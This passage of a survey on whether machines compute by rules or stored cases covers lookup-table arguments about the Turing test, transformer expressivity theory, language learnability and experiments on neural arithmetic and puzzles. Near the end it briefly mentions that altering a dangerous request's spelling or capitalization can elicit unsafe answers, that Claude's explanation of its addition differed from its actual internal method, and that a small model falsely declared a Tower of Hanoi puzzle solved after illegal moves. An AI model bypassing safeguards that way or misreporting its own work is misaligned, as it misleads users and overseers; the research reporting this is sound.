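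A table with this general capacity needs entries for at least half of all possible series of remarks, and their number grows exponentially with length. To estimate how many entries could exist, Shieber assumes that the smallest region that can store a bit is about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across and that the accessible universe is full of such regions. This gives 10<sup>184</sup> bits, which he rounds up to 10<sup>200</sup>. Written English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2<sup>n</sup> plausible series with *n* characters. This number exceeds 10<sup>200</sup> once *n* reaches about 670, or 140 words, which a person can say in less than a minute.

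The result hardly depends on the storage estimate, because doubling the storage allows only one more character. If the universe could hold 10<sup>1,200</sup> bits, the table would run out after about 800 words, or four minutes. Shieber also answers Block's suggestion that matter might be infinitely divisible. According to work in quantum gravity, the amount of information a region can hold depends on its surface area, however finely one can divide the matter inside.

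Shieber (2014) later added, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, that the machine has to fetch its replies. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so storage too far away is useless during the test, and the size of the universe no longer matters. The calculation allows a store with a radius of about 13.5 light-seconds, or four million kilometres. The table below shows how long a test the machine could pass under different assumptions.

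| Storage | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, packed as densely as possible | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, allowing time for signals to travel | 26.9 seconds |
| Limited by surface area, allowing time for signals to travel | 18.0 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

At Shieber's speaking rate of 200 words a minute, 5.6 seconds is about nineteen words. He concludes that tests with these limits are too short to count as Turing tests.

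The argument assumes that the machine does not know in advance what the interrogator will say. If an interrogator keeps to topics the programmers prepared for, a small table may be enough. Shieber points out that someone who only reads a transcript can't rule this out, so the test fully convinces only the person who asked the questions. The argument also assumes that the machine has no outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that needs hardly any storage and is plainly not intelligent. It takes two tests at once by sending each interrogator's messages to the other, much like Block's chess player Jones.

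Shieber grants Block's point about logical possibility, so his claim is about evidence, not definition. A positive pregnancy test is excellent evidence of pregnancy, but testing positive is not what it means to be pregnant. Imagining a world where stones test positive would refute a definition of pregnancy as testing positive, but it would not make the test less reliable in our world, where stones don't. Similarly, the logical possibility of a table that could exist only under different laws of physics gives us no reason to suspect that a machine in our world uses one.

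Passing the test repeatedly shows that a machine can reply sensibly to a wide range of remarks without storing a separate reply to each. Concluding that the machine is intelligent requires a further premise, that anything with this ability is intelligent. Shieber says that he has not established this premise, only that Block's example does not refute it once we take physical limits into account. Searle would reject it, because a formal program can have this ability without a table of stored replies.

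Pruss (2024), in *A tweak to the Turing test*, suggests adding a memory limit to the rules because we already know that a table could in principle pass, so passing alone is no evidence that machines can think. He would limit the machine's memory to within a factor of ten of a human's, which he estimates at about 10<sup>15</sup> bits. By Shieber's method, a table with 10<sup>15</sup> entries would run out after about 50 characters. Block's reply to Dennett shows that a behaviourist could not include such a limit in a *definition* of intelligence, but it is unobjectionable as part of a test.

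### Growth as a dividing line

These calculations all depend on particular numbers, such as twenty lines of digits or a minute of speech. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, draws a more general distinction. Computer scientists ask how the time or storage a task requires grows with the size of the input, *n*. They usually call a method efficient if its requirements grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>, and inefficient if they grow exponentially, like 2<sup>n</sup>. Long multiplication is efficient in this sense, while the size of a table of conversations grows exponentially.

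Aaronson places the distinction between polynomial and exponential time between a finer one and a coarser one. The difference between *n* steps and 2*n* steps is too small to matter to philosophy, since it can depend on the design of the machine. The difference between finite and infinite ignores too much, since a 400-page book and a collection of every possible 400-page book are both finite. The polynomial-exponential distinction is an imperfect guide to what is practical. A method that takes 1.00000001<sup>n</sup> steps is exponential, but it would be far faster on ordinary inputs than a polynomial one that takes *n*<sup>10,000</sup>. Computer scientists use the distinction because methods that come up in practice are rarely like these.

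Aaronson applies this first to the question of whether a program could pass the Turing test. He supposes that two people never exchange more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A finite table could then list everything the second person would say, and a computer could in principle follow it. This logical possibility is enough to refute the claim that no program could pass. Anyone who thinks computers cannot pass the test has to claim instead that they would need exponentially large resources. Aaronson directs this point at the physicist Roger Penrose, who had used Gödel's work to argue that no computer can do what human mathematicians do. In 2011 Aaronson said there was no compelling evidence for the claim about resources and little hope of proving it. Large language models are now strong evidence against it, because they hold long conversations with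 far less storage than any such table would need.

The second application is to Searle's Chinese Room. Aaronson describes critics who say the thought experiment is persuasive only because readers imagine something as simple as a giant table. To explain how a compact program could converse so well, they argue, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting because it would mean that an efficient program might have a mind while a table that gives exactly the same answers does not. But he declines to say whether the reply is correct.

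If efficient growth is part of what it means to have a mind, then whether a machine had a mind during a ten-minute conversation would depend partly on conversations that nobody could ever have. Efficient growth concerns how a system's requirements would change as conversations got longer without limit, and Aaronson doubts that it even makes sense to extend the Turing test to conversations of every length. Block's computer that calculates the movement of every particle in a person's body would also meet the condition, since it needs no more equipment for a year than for an hour. Anyone who shares his doubts about that machine cannot accept efficient growth as a definition of intelligence.

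The proposal is more plausible if efficiency is only evidence of what happens inside the system. Aaronson suggests that asking whether someone knows Spanish is roughly asking whether they have a method for answering a large, perhaps unlimited, range of questions in a reasonable time. Choi's measure, which also depends on growth, similarly equates knowing with a fact about how a system produces its answers. A compact system must exploit patterns in its task, but its method need not use all the concepts that people would. Levesque's short book is tiny compared with the table it replaces, yet someone can follow it perfectly without knowing what a number is.

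## What neural networks of fixed size can compute, 2017 to 2026

The few pages of instructions in Levesque's book are enough to add any of 10<sup>200</sup> lists of numbers. Large language models also answer far more questions than anyone could list, but nobody wrote their instructions. Almost all of them are *transformers*, a kind of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Training sets the strengths of the network's connections, called *weights*, which stay fixed while people use the model. Whether a model with fixed weights can capture an unbounded language depends on what memory it can use.

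### One token at a time

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Cui, Wei and He explain in *Position* (2026) that a trained transformer is a fixed function. It takes a sequence of tokens no longer than its context window and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A separate rule picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The system adds this token to the text and applies the same function again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 applications.

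Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe what happens in each application:

1. The model converts each token into a list of numbers that also reflects its position.
2. For each position, it scores that position and all earlier ones for relevance, and takes a weighted average of the information there. This step is called *attention*. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
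3. A small network processes the numbers at each position separately.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Each repetition is a *layer* with its own weights.
5. The numbers at the last position determine the probabilities for the next token.

A layer uses the same weights at every position, so in principle the same instructions apply to text of any length.

### The equivalent table

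A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of one million tokens has 100,000<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or 10<sup>5,000,000</sup>, ways to fill the window. The model gives fixed probabilities for the next token in each context, so a table with one row per context would behave the same way. Such a table exists in the mathematical sense, and it would have far more rows than Block's 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations.

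The model itself is much smaller. A trillion weights of 16 bits each occupy 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, or two terabytes. They cannot contain a separate entry for each context, so the model has to use the same weights for a great many contexts. This is the finite version of the procedure argument. It does not rule out a large store of remembered passages, since two terabytes can hold a great deal of text.

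A transformer with a fixed context window covers only finitely many contexts, so it cannot check a string of brackets longer than its window. Real computers and brains also have finite memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has at most 2<sup>128,000,000,000</sup> memory states, so it cannot match brackets nested to every depth either. Finite memory is therefore no reason to deny that a transformer has an ability we attribute to laptops and people.

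We still say that a laptop can run a general program for matching brackets, because the program would work unchanged with more memory. Theorists have to idealize a transformer to ask whether the same is true of it. Their conclusions depend on how precise its numbers are, how many layers it has and how many tokens it can write before it answers.

### Matching brackets in a single pass

A string of round brackets such as (()()) is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as you read from left to right.

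Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with *hard attention*, which takes information only from the position with the highest score, cannot recognize balanced strings of every length. Hahn showed that one can set some of the brackets so that they attract nearly all the attention. The transformer's answer then depends on a limited number of the remaining brackets, however long the string is, even though the others can still determine whether it balances. The same method works for *parity*, which is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. Changing any one digit changes the right answer, so a transformer that ignores some of the digits must make mistakes.

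A finite-state device can recognize parity with only two states, but a transformer with hard attention cannot recognize it. Hard-attention transformers can, however, recognize a's followed by equally many b's, which no finite-state device can do, by checking that the first half of the string contains no b and the second half contains no a. The Chomsky hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to which languages are difficult for transformers.

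Real models use *soft attention*, which averages over many positions and can be used to count. To check whether brackets balance, a model can assign 1 to each opening bracket and −1 to each closing bracket. If attention gives equal weight to every position so far, the average is negative when closing brackets outnumber opening ones and zero when the numbers are equal. One layer can compute this average at every position, and a second can check whether it was ever negative. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar counting program for brackets nested at most four deep.

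The method needs precise numbers. The average at the end is 0.002 for a string of 1,000 brackets with 501 opening ones, but only 0.000002 for a string of a million with 500,001. With a fixed number of digits, the average for a long enough string rounds to zero, and the error can't be detected. Theorists therefore often assume *logarithmic precision*, meaning that the number of digits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. In this example, a string a thousand times longer needs three more decimal places.

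*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) considers strings of brackets with a reset symbol that cancels everything before it. A single layer without position information cannot recognize these strings, because its average is the same wherever the reset occurs, but a two-layer transformer learned to recognize them well.

With soft attention, a single token has less influence as the input gets longer. Hahn's results imply that the model then becomes less confident on tasks like parity. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, nevertheless constructed a transformer that recognizes parity perfectly. They also made it arbitrarily confident by using *layer normalization*, a common step that rescales the numbers within the network. Hahn had taken the practical success of transformers to suggest that models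 too weak for the formal languages linguists study may still approximate natural language well.

A more general limit comes from the number of layers. Each layer processes all positions at once, which makes training fast, but a single pass has only as many successive stages as layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass with logarithmic precision can solve only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>. Circuits can solve these problems in a fixed number of stages, using components that count how many of their inputs are on. The number of components may grow with the input's length, but no faster than some fixed power of it.

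Matching round brackets is in this class, but evaluating a formula such as (true and (false or true)) probably is not, because the value of each outer bracket depends on the values inside it and the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. This is uncertain because nobody has proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal also stress that their limit applies to sufficiently long inputs, so a model might easily evaluate every formula anyone would write. The limit also covers only a single pass, not a model that reads its own output.

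### Writing down the steps

A model can write out intermediate steps before its answer, a method known as *chain of thought*. To evaluate the formula above, it can first write "(true and true)", with the inner bracket replaced by its value, and then write "true". Each step is simple, and a more deeply nested formula takes more steps but not more layers.

With the same method, a transformer can simulate a Turing machine even though it cannot erase what it has written. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes tokens that record the new state, the symbol printed and the direction of movement. It adds up the earlier movements to locate the current square, then reads the symbol recorded the last time the machine was there. For example, a machine that starts on square 1 and moves right, right and left is now on square 2, so the transformer reads the symbol recorded for the second step,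 when the machine was last on that square.

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how much a transformer can do with a given number of written steps. The results in the table assume logarithmic precision, and those in the two middle rows also assume attention that averages only over the highest-scoring positions.

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
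| About log *n* | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to *n* | Every problem that takes about *n* steps, and none that needs more than about *n*<sup>2</sup> |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Whatever a Turing machine can decide |

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that even a small increase in the number of steps lets a transformer solve problems it could not solve before.

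A class of systems is *Turing-complete* if it can carry out every Turing machine's computation. Early proofs that transformers are Turing-complete used hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to soft attention, provided that the model has information about how far apart tokens are.

### One model or a series of models

Cui and colleagues point out that most of these proofs let the context window or the precision grow with the input. The proofs are therefore about a series of larger and larger models, much as Choi's adding circuits need more components for longer numbers, and do not show that any one model of fixed size is Turing-complete.

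The model's size can grow slowly as computations get longer. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a low-precision transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing a number of tokens proportional to *t*, if its number of layers grows in proportion to log *t*. A million steps then require about twice as many layers as a thousand. But the model still has to grow, whereas a Turing machine's instructions stay the same however long it runs.

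Cui and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and ask what happens when the text no longer fits in the model's context window. Another part of the system must then decide which tokens the model receives. They compare three arrangements.

| When the text is too long for the window | What the whole system can do | Can it match brackets to any depth? |
|---|---|---|
| A summary replaces the earlier text | No more than a finite-state device | No |
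| The text forms a queue. The model reads the front, the first token drops out and a new one joins the back | As much as a Turing machine with space proportional to the input | Yes |
| The model reads from and writes to an external memory | As much as any Turing machine | Yes |

A summary of limited length can take only finitely many forms, so it fails at matching brackets for the same reason as any finite-state device. A queue keeps the whole string, so the system can go through it repeatedly and remove a matched pair on each pass. For example, (()) becomes () and then nothing. Cui and colleagues show that a transformer with a window of only two tokens is enough for this kind of queue system.

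Cui and colleagues note that if a system with external memory can call another program to run any code, it is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. Its Turing completeness may then reflect the external tools more than the model.

In September 2026, Qiao, Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They proved that no single transformer of fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even if it writes out its steps. On long enough inputs, rounding gives different positions the same code and turns small attention weights into zero. But a system that uses such transformers in a loop, with a memory and some simple tools, can carry out any Turing machine's computation.

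Qiao and colleagues also considered a fixed transformer with unlimited precision. In an input of *n* tokens, changing any one token other than the last can alter the output by at most a constant times (log *n*)<sup>*L* − 1</sup>/*n*, where *L* is the number of layers. This bound shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the model cannot keep a fixed margin of confidence on tasks where one token changes the answer. However, their transformer has no layer normalization, which Chiang and Cholak used to restore confidence.

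On present evidence, a fixed model on its own is limited in the same way as a laptop whose storage can't be expanded. With an external memory, it can be part of a system with fixed instructions and unlimited workspace, like Turing's person with a supply of paper.

### Identifying a language and producing it

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. The theory of learning from examples goes back to a 1967 theorem by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the theorem and defends it against misreadings.

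In Gold's model, a learner receives sentences from an unknown language one at a time. Every sentence of the language eventually appears, but the learner is never told that a string does not belong to it. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always right.

Brackets show why this can be impossible. Suppose the unknown language is either the set of balanced bracket strings up to some maximum depth or the set of all balanced bracket strings. A teacher who wants to defeat the learner starts with strings of depth one. Once the learner guesses that the maximum depth is one, the teacher introduces strings of depth two, and so on.

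If the learner keeps changing its guess to match the depth of the teacher's examples, it never settles on one language. The teacher can still make sure that every balanced string eventually appears, which makes the language with no maximum depth the right answer. If the learner instead stops matching the depth, perhaps because it decides that there is no maximum, the teacher stays at the current depth forever. The learner is then wrong about a language that does have a maximum.

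The theorem applies to every possible learner, whatever its memory or biases, but it concerns collections of languages. Any single language is learnable in Gold's sense, because a learner that always guesses English will be right about English. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages are related. An infinite collection in which no two languages share a sentence is easy to learn, because the first sentence identifies the language. Johnson criticizes writers who attribute the difficulty to the complexity of sentences within a language.

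A small change in what a learner is allowed to do can also make an impossible task possible. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) studies learners that may give a short list of guesses each time. Two guesses are enough for the bracket languages. One is always that the maximum depth is the greatest seen so far, and the other is that there is no maximum.

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) replaced Gold's task of identifying the language with the task of generating new strings from it. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language and is one it has not yet seen. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, including lists for which Gold's task is impossible.

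This is easy for the bracket languages. The learner can produce (), then ()(), and so on, skipping any string it has already seen. These strings have depth one, so they belong to every language on the list. The learner is therefore right from the start, without needing to find out whether the language has a maximum depth.

In general, the candidates may have no strings in common, so the algorithm tracks which ones fit the examples so far and moves towards narrower ones, so that its strings eventually stay within the true language. It must be able to test whether a string belongs to a candidate, and the true language must be on the list. If the list is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough for the algorithm to keep producing valid strings. No fixed number is always enough to identify the true language. If one candidate contains all strings and the other only those of even length, any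 number of even-length examples fits both.

The algorithm may produce only a narrow part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that a learner whose target is the set of all strings could produce only strings of even length forever, making no mistakes but missing infinitely many strings. Later work has partly overcome this. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) reports a 2025 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei that a learner can always cover more than a vanishing share of the language.

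The theorem implies that a system can produce valid new sentences without limit and still not have identified the language they belong to. Unlimited output alone is therefore weak evidence that the system has found the rules for the whole language. The theorem is not about transformers, and it does not specify how many examples a learner needs from an infinite list.

### How long the examples have to be

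Training texts have a limited length, so a model that has really learned to match brackets must handle longer strings than it was trained on. This ability is called length generalization, and theorists want to know how long the training strings must be to guarantee it. They usually label each string as balanced or not, which is information Gold's learner never gets. They also assume that the learner sees every string up to some length and makes no mistakes on them.

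Much of this work uses C-RASP, a small programming language in which programs count the symbols so far and compare the totals, as the bracket test does. Xinting Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, on tasks C-RASP can express, an idealized transformer generalizes to longer inputs once its training strings are long enough, but their result does not specify the length required. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) sought a definite length that could be calculated from the complexity of the task.

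Yang and colleagues proved in 2026 that there is no general way to calculate this length, even for transformers with two layers. If there were, one could decide whether any two counting programs accept the same strings by comparing them on every string up to that length. Deciding this is impossible because counting programs can represent equations in whole numbers, and no program can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution.

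This result assumes that the model does not round its numbers during attention. If it rounds everything to a fixed precision, one can calculate a sufficient length for the training strings, but that length may grow exponentially with the size of the model. For example, the rule "accept strings with at least 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) a's" gives the same answers as "accept nothing" on all shorter strings, so training on those strings cannot show which rule is right. Kripke's plus and quus likewise differ only beyond the examples.

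In October 2026, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn made this more precise in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. They calculated a length *C* from the sizes of two fixed-precision transformers. If the two agree on every string up to length *C*, they agree on all strings. So finitely many examples can single out a rule if we know it belongs to a model of limited size. An engineer can check a model's size, though Kripke's sceptic would not grant the same assumption about a person.

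The proof relies on the fact that these transformers, which have no information about position, can pass through only a limited number of internal states and can never return to an earlier one. After *C* symbols, there is nothing new to observe. These transformers also cannot match brackets, because even checking a row of bracket pairs of any length requires returning to the same state after each pair.

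Henry and colleagues also found that a few long examples can be more useful than many short ones. Suppose the alphabet has two letters and *C* is 20. In the worst case, only about one in a million 20-letter strings goes through all the stages, so the guarantee requires about a million times as many examples as with much longer strings.

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, lets transformers solve far more problems in principle, but idealized training on shorter examples is not guaranteed to find those solutions. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) showed in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that if length generalization must be guaranteed, a transformer with a finite vocabulary and standard positional encodings stays within TC<sup>0</sup>, even with chain of thought.

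One obstacle is finding the latest entry for a particular square of the tape in a long record. Kraus and colleagues solve this by giving each square its own *signpost* token and recording each change to the square as a pair of symbols, old and new. If a square has changed from 0 to 1 three times and from 1 to 0 twice, it now contains 1. The transformer only has to compare two counts, which it can do at any length. With this format, an idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, but the vocabulary has to grow with the number of squares.

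A model can work in practice without a guarantee. The theorems require a learner to be right about strings of every length, so a model could match brackets perfectly in every program people ever write and still not meet that standard.

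## Whether trained models use rules or stored cases, 2018 to 2026

Theorems about idealized transformers do not establish what a particular network has learned. To find out, researchers test networks on cases missing from their training data or examine their internal computations. No finite test can show that a network has a rule that covers every case, but a well-chosen test can rule out some kinds of lists of stored cases.

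### Commands with a new verb

Someone who knows what "twice" means and learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni tested whether neural networks could do the same. They invented SCAN, a small language of commands with 13 words and no recursion. "Jump twice" means jumping two times, and "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times in a row. The grammar produces 20,910 commands, and the network has to translate each one into a sequence of actions.

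Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and dominated machine translation before transformers. They trained each of 180 versions five times. The table gives the best result on each test.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
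| "Turn left" alone, and other verbs in every combination | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and other verbs in every combination | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The first result rules out a stored list of whole commands, because such a list would have no entry for a command that was missing from training. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of its test commands right. But the pieces of those commands had often appeared in training in other combinations. The "jump" result shows that the network had no rule for "twice" that applied to every verb. It did better with "turn left" because the action of turning left had appeared in many other training commands, such as "walk left".

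The network improved gradually with more examples, getting 38.3% of the remaining "jump" combinations right after training with eight different ones and 88.4% after training with 32. A speaker with a general rule for "twice" would not need any of these examples. Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One could handle "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

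The networks failed on longer commands partly because they stopped too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced them to continue to the correct length, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. So the networks had learned more than the first score reflected, but they were far from mastering long commands.

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes two follow-up experiments. The first tested networks on new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and again found that they did not learn compositionally. In the second, convolutional networks, which have a different design, did better, but their errors were unsystematic, as if they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

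These were small networks that learned one tiny language from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about today's large language models. They still show that a network's score depends heavily on which cases the researchers withhold from training, because a network can get almost every randomly chosen new case right and almost every case of another kind wrong.

### New sentence structures

Large language models write sentences that nobody has written before. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. About 67% of the model's sentences had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. This is a stricter test than checking whether the words are new, because sentences with different words, such as "Ann sleeps" and "Bob snores", can have the same structure. This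 result shows that GPT-2 was not just repeating stored sentences or swapping words in stored sentence patterns.

Novelty is easy to achieve. A program that strings words together at random will almost never repeat a sentence, and mistakes can also produce new structures, as in "the dog are barking". Griffiths and colleagues answer that the new sentences language models produce generally follow the rules of syntax, unlike random strings of words.

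Even grammatical novelty requires few rules, since the seven-rule grammar for "Ann thinks that Bob says that it is raining" can always produce a sentence with deeper nesting than any in a given collection of text. So the 67% figure shows that GPT-2 could recombine parts of sentences, but not how much English grammar it had learned. The figure also doesn't show whether the sentences were true or fitted the conversation. Griffiths and colleagues note that models make factual errors in perfectly grammatical sentences.

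The figure should also be compared with human writing, because long sentences can have so many structures that people, too, must often write new ones. Griffiths and colleagues report that new short word sequences were about as common in GPT-2's output as in human text.

### Practice at generalizing

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought must use structured symbols because it is productive and systematic. Griffiths and colleagues answer that modern networks now show similar abilities when held to the same standards as people, so these abilities are no longer evidence that the mind works by manipulating symbols. They say that a gap in compositionality remains between networks and people, but that it is "smaller than ever".

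According to the review, new network designs explain only part of the improvement. Larger models and more data also help, as does *meta-learning*, in which a network is trained to learn new tasks. Networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still fail to generalize systematically, as the SCAN networks did.

In ordinary training, a network learns one task from one set of examples. In meta-learning, it trains on a long series of small tasks, each with a few examples to learn from and some new cases to solve. Training rewards it for getting the new cases right. For example, "dax" might mean "jump" in one task and "walk" in the next, and each task might ask for "dax twice". Because the meaning changes, the network can do well only by taking it from each task's examples, rather than memorizing it, and combining it with "twice".

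The practice tasks also determine how the network generalizes. Griffiths and colleagues describe a series of tasks in which a network learns categories of objects from a few pictures. If the right answers always depend on one feature, such as shape or colour, the network learns to use that feature for new categories too. Large language models seem to acquire something similar from ordinary text, since they can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights.

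Meta-learning partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that nothing in a network's design makes it systematic, because training can do so. But a defender of symbols can point out that the training tasks come from grammars, programs and other symbolic systems. Griffiths and colleagues accept this and conclude that symbols are a good description of the problem that people and networks both solve, though the process that solves it may be quite different.

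The amount of training data also complicates the comparison with people. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas the review puts a human learner's experience at roughly 10 million to 100 million. Another complication is that models are unsystematic in ways that matter in practice. For example, changing the capitalization or spelling of a dangerous request can lead a model to answer it unsafely. People are not perfectly systematic either, and both people and models judge logical arguments less accurately when the conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

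### How a model adds 36 and 59

Two systems can give the same answers by different methods, so researchers also look inside models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for *features*, which are patterns of activity in the network that respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced how some features activate others.

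The model used two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One route added something near 36 to something near 60 and got a rough sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The model adds two numbers by combining a table of last digits with a rough estimate of the sum, so it is not using a pure lookup table. The table of last digits needs only 100 entries, while a table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000. Schoolchildren learn the same 100 sums but combine them by carrying, which the model doesn't need to do because it has the rough estimate.

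The two-route method is a procedure with a limited range, because it works only if the estimate is less than five away from the true sum. This is easy for two-digit numbers. For twenty-digit numbers, the estimate would already have to be almost exactly right, so the method would need something more to handle them.

The researchers found that the model uses the same stored fact in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year volume 36 appeared. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 and 9" feature with the "9 and 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. One internal state therefore contributes to many answers, which is the kind of evidence Evans wanted for a rule. He could only imagine waiting for an illness to damage a speaker's knowledge,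 but researchers can change a network's internal state directly.

When the researchers prompted the model to explain how it had got 95, its output described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is the method taught in school, which is common in the model's training text, but the researchers found a different method inside the model. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses a rule. The researchers' account is also incomplete because their technique captures only part of what happens in the network.

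Other work has found similarly mixed methods. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in several language models as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to particular patterns in the numbers, and each makes certain answers more likely. One neuron might boost answers between 80 and 100, while another boosts those ending in 5. No single neuron does the sum, but their combined effect usually produces the right answer.

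Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, or coil. A position on a helix can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as that of last digits. The models add by combining positions, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward five hours from nine brings it to two. This method looks more unified than a bag of heuristics. The two descriptions may apply to different models, or describe similar processes at different levels of detail.

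### Adding longer numbers

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models add two numbers of up to 100 digits. The researchers gave each model 100 problems of each length and asked for just the answer. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Without tools, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

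There are about 10<sup>40</sup> pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so the correct answers cannot have come from a table of sums. The mistakes are more informative, because most of them were of two kinds that a person adding in columns might also make:

- **Misalignment.** The model adds one number as if its digits were in the wrong columns. For 555555 + 123456, it might begin its answer as if the first number were 5555550.
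- **Close carries.** The model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For 10 + 19 it might write 39, and for 11 + 19 it might write 20.

Together they explain about 63% of GPT-5's mistakes, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Close-carry mistakes look largely like random slips. If a model has the same small chance *p* of a slip at each close carry, it gets through *n* of them without a slip with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2% and there are 15 close carries, which is typical for numbers of about 75 digits, it would make no slips 74% of the time. Bie and colleagues found that this formula often matches the pattern of errors quite well. A person who knows how to add but occasionally loses concentration would show a similar pattern.

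Other mistakes are less like the ones people make. GPT-5 added more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. The rule for adding in columns is the same for numbers of any length. GPT-5's method covered far more sums than any table could, but it still depended on how the numbers were divided into tokens.

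Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. It usually wrote a short Python program, and it went wrong only when it did not use the program or miscopied the result. The whole system then had a general procedure for addition, which Python supplied. The model recognized that the problem called for addition and passed Python the right numbers.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one.

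The solution is recursive. To move *n* discs, a solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, and then moves the *n* − 1 discs onto it. If *n* − 1 discs take *m* moves, *n* discs take 2*m* + 1. One disc takes one move, so two take three, three take seven, and *n* take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. The instructions stay the same length, but each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so the puzzle tests whether a system that can state a short procedure can also carry it out over many steps.

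In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out long chains of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, which need 127 and 255 moves, and almost never succeeded with more. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

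*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of a small model, Qwen3-4B, failing to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs, which takes at least 127 moves. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It continued with more illegal moves and, at move 63, wrote that all the discs had reached the right peg.

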